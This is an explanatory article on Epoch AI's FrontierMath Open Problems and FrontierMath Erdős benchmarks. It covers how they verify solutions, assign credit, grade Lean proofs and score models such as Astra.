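Epoch AI began looking for a successor well before Tier 4 was saturated. In May 2026, Greg Burnham argued that new reasoning benchmarks would have to give up at least one of four conveniences: text-only tasks, short tasks, easy grading, and human experts who outperform the AI. Epoch AI's two newer mathematics benchmarks both use questions that no human had answered.

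In FrontierMath: Open Problems, launched in January 2026, models try to find mathematical objects that nobody had found before. For each problem, Epoch AI has a program called a verifier, which can check a proposed solution without needing a known one. For example, one problem is to find a Hadamard matrix of order 668, a square grid of 668 rows filled with 1 and −1 in which any two rows agree in exactly half of their positions. A computer can check all 222,778 pairs of rows almost instantly. In August, Epoch AI provisionally marked the problem as solved by AI, after an Anthropic researcher reported a solution by three people and Claude.

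Epoch AI sorts the FrontierMath Open Problems by how much a solution would matter to mathematicians. Sorting them into difficulty tiers would be guesswork, because nobody knows how hard an unsolved problem is. The first one that AI solved was a 2019 conjecture by Will Brian and Paul Larson, which Brian had categorized as "Moderately Interesting", according to Human Progress' *First AI Solution on FrontierMath Open Problems*.

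Ratings of importance can be wrong too. Epoch AI removed that problem in July after deciding in hindsight that it was not notable enough. It had removed another in March because a solution would not have been publishable in its own right. Epoch AI removed both problems only after AI had solved them, which makes it hard to keep a consistent count of what AI has achieved.

*FrontierMath Erdős* (Adamczewski and Bloom, 2026) points out that the benchmark's reliance on verifiers rules out most of mathematics. Most open questions call for a proof of a general statement rather than an object that a program can check. A verifier also can't confirm that no such object exists, so a problem is impossible to solve if its object does not exist. Epoch AI estimates that 10–40% of the problems are impossible for this reason. Verifiers can also be faulty, and when Epoch AI expanded the collection to 50 problems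 in July, it removed two others because their verifiers might have rejected correct solutions.

Credit is also difficult to assign because there is no fixed protocol for who may take part. Epoch AI at first counted a problem as solved by AI only if the AI had clearly contributed the core ideas. A team then solved the inverse Galois problem for the group M23, which asks for a polynomial whose roots have a particular symmetry. One author said separating the human reasoning from the AI's would be practically impossible. Epoch AI credited the humans. In September it introduced a third label, "human + AI", for problems that people would probably not have solved without AI.

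Ownership has improved with Open Problems, which Epoch AI alone owns. Anyone can buy access to the verifiers, though OpenAI is the only customer so far.

### FrontierMath Erdős

The second successor requires proofs. Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) introduced 68 conjectures posed or popularized by the mathematician Paul Erdős, all open in August 2026. Thomas Bloom, who runs a website that catalogs Erdős's problems, chose them from 652 unsolved ones. A model must prove or disprove each conjecture in Lean, so it can solve a false conjecture by disproving it. It gets one attempt at each, which ends when it has spent $300 or worked for 72 hours. It has no internet access but can search an offline library of 476,000 mathematics papers.

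In the first official run, Astra solved two of the 68 problems (3%). GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-5.5, Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Fable 5 solved none. The lead is too small to be significant by itself, since when two equal models solve two problems between them, one model will have solved both half the time.

Epoch AI then gave Astra more attempts with larger budgets and different setups. These attempts do not count toward the official score, but they help explain it.

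| Problem | Result | Successful attempts | Cost of each solution |
|---|---|---|---|
| 74 | Disproved | 6 of 6 | $47 to $271 |
| 126 | Proved | 4 of 4 | $154 to $249 |
| 1 | Disproved | 2 of 4 | $405 and $1,384 |
| 548 | Proved | 1 of 3 | $363 |
| 571 | Proved | 1 of 3 | $617 |

Over all the attempts, Astra solved five problems at least once, or 7% of the set. None of the 172 attempts at the remaining problems succeeded. Astra solved problems 74 and 126 every time, always for less than $300, but every solution to the other three cost more than that. Its 3% score therefore depended little on luck and a good deal on the budget. Computing costs for all the attempts came to more than $220,000, compared with about $20,000 for the official run.

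Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) lists 17 of the 68 problems as solved by 29 October, including those solved outside Epoch AI's tests. Many of the solutions came from a single OpenAI release of more than 700 proofs. OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* dates the release to 6 October and credits the proofs to an internal model.

The 17 solved problems are 25% of the set, but this figure is not comparable with Astra's 3% because it counts successes by anyone, at any cost and after any number of failures. The mathematician Terence Tao had said in a 2026 lecture that nobody can calculate AI's success rate in mathematics because people announce its successes but not its failures. Adamczewski and Bloom built the benchmark to avoid this problem.

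As of 29 October, no model that Epoch AI had evaluated had training data from later than June 2026, so none had trained on the proofs published in October. Newer models soon will, and a fair comparison can then use at most 51 problems.

Requiring Lean makes grading reliable, but it also means a model can find a correct argument and still fail. When an OpenAI model disproved another of Erdős's conjectures, on distances between points in the plane, the written proof took 18 pages. The later Lean version took 1.2 million lines, mainly because Lean's library lacked a deep theorem that the written proof could cite. A model with $300 to spend could not have formalized that proof, so a low score may understate its mathematical ability.

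First Proof avoids this problem by accepting ordinary written proofs, which people have to grade. Adamczewski and Bloom report that in its second round, thirty referees reviewed 39 submissions from four AI systems, and seven of the ten problems had at least one passing submission.

Bloom's selection also reflects one mathematician's taste. Seven of the problems are about Sidon sets, which are sets of numbers whose pairwise sums are all different, and one new idea might solve several of them. The benchmark also counts the Hadwiger–Nelson problem three times. The problem is to find the fewest colors needed to color the plane so that no two points at distance 1 have the same color. The answer is known to be 5, 6 or 7, and the benchmark has a separate conjecture for each. A model that proved one of them could then disprove the other two and gain 4.4 percentage points from a single discovery,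 more than Astra scored on the whole set.

| | Tier 4 | Open Problems | FrontierMath Erdős |
|---|---|---|---|
| Problems | 43, of which 41 private | 50 at the end of July 2026 | 68 |
| Is a solution known in advance? | Yes | No | No |
| How experts rank or choose problems | Difficulty for people | Importance | Interest and difficulty, in one group |
| What the model submits | A final answer | An object a program can check | A Lean proof or disproof |
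| Main sacrifice | The argument behind the answer | Most questions that need a proof | Correct arguments that are too costly to formalize |
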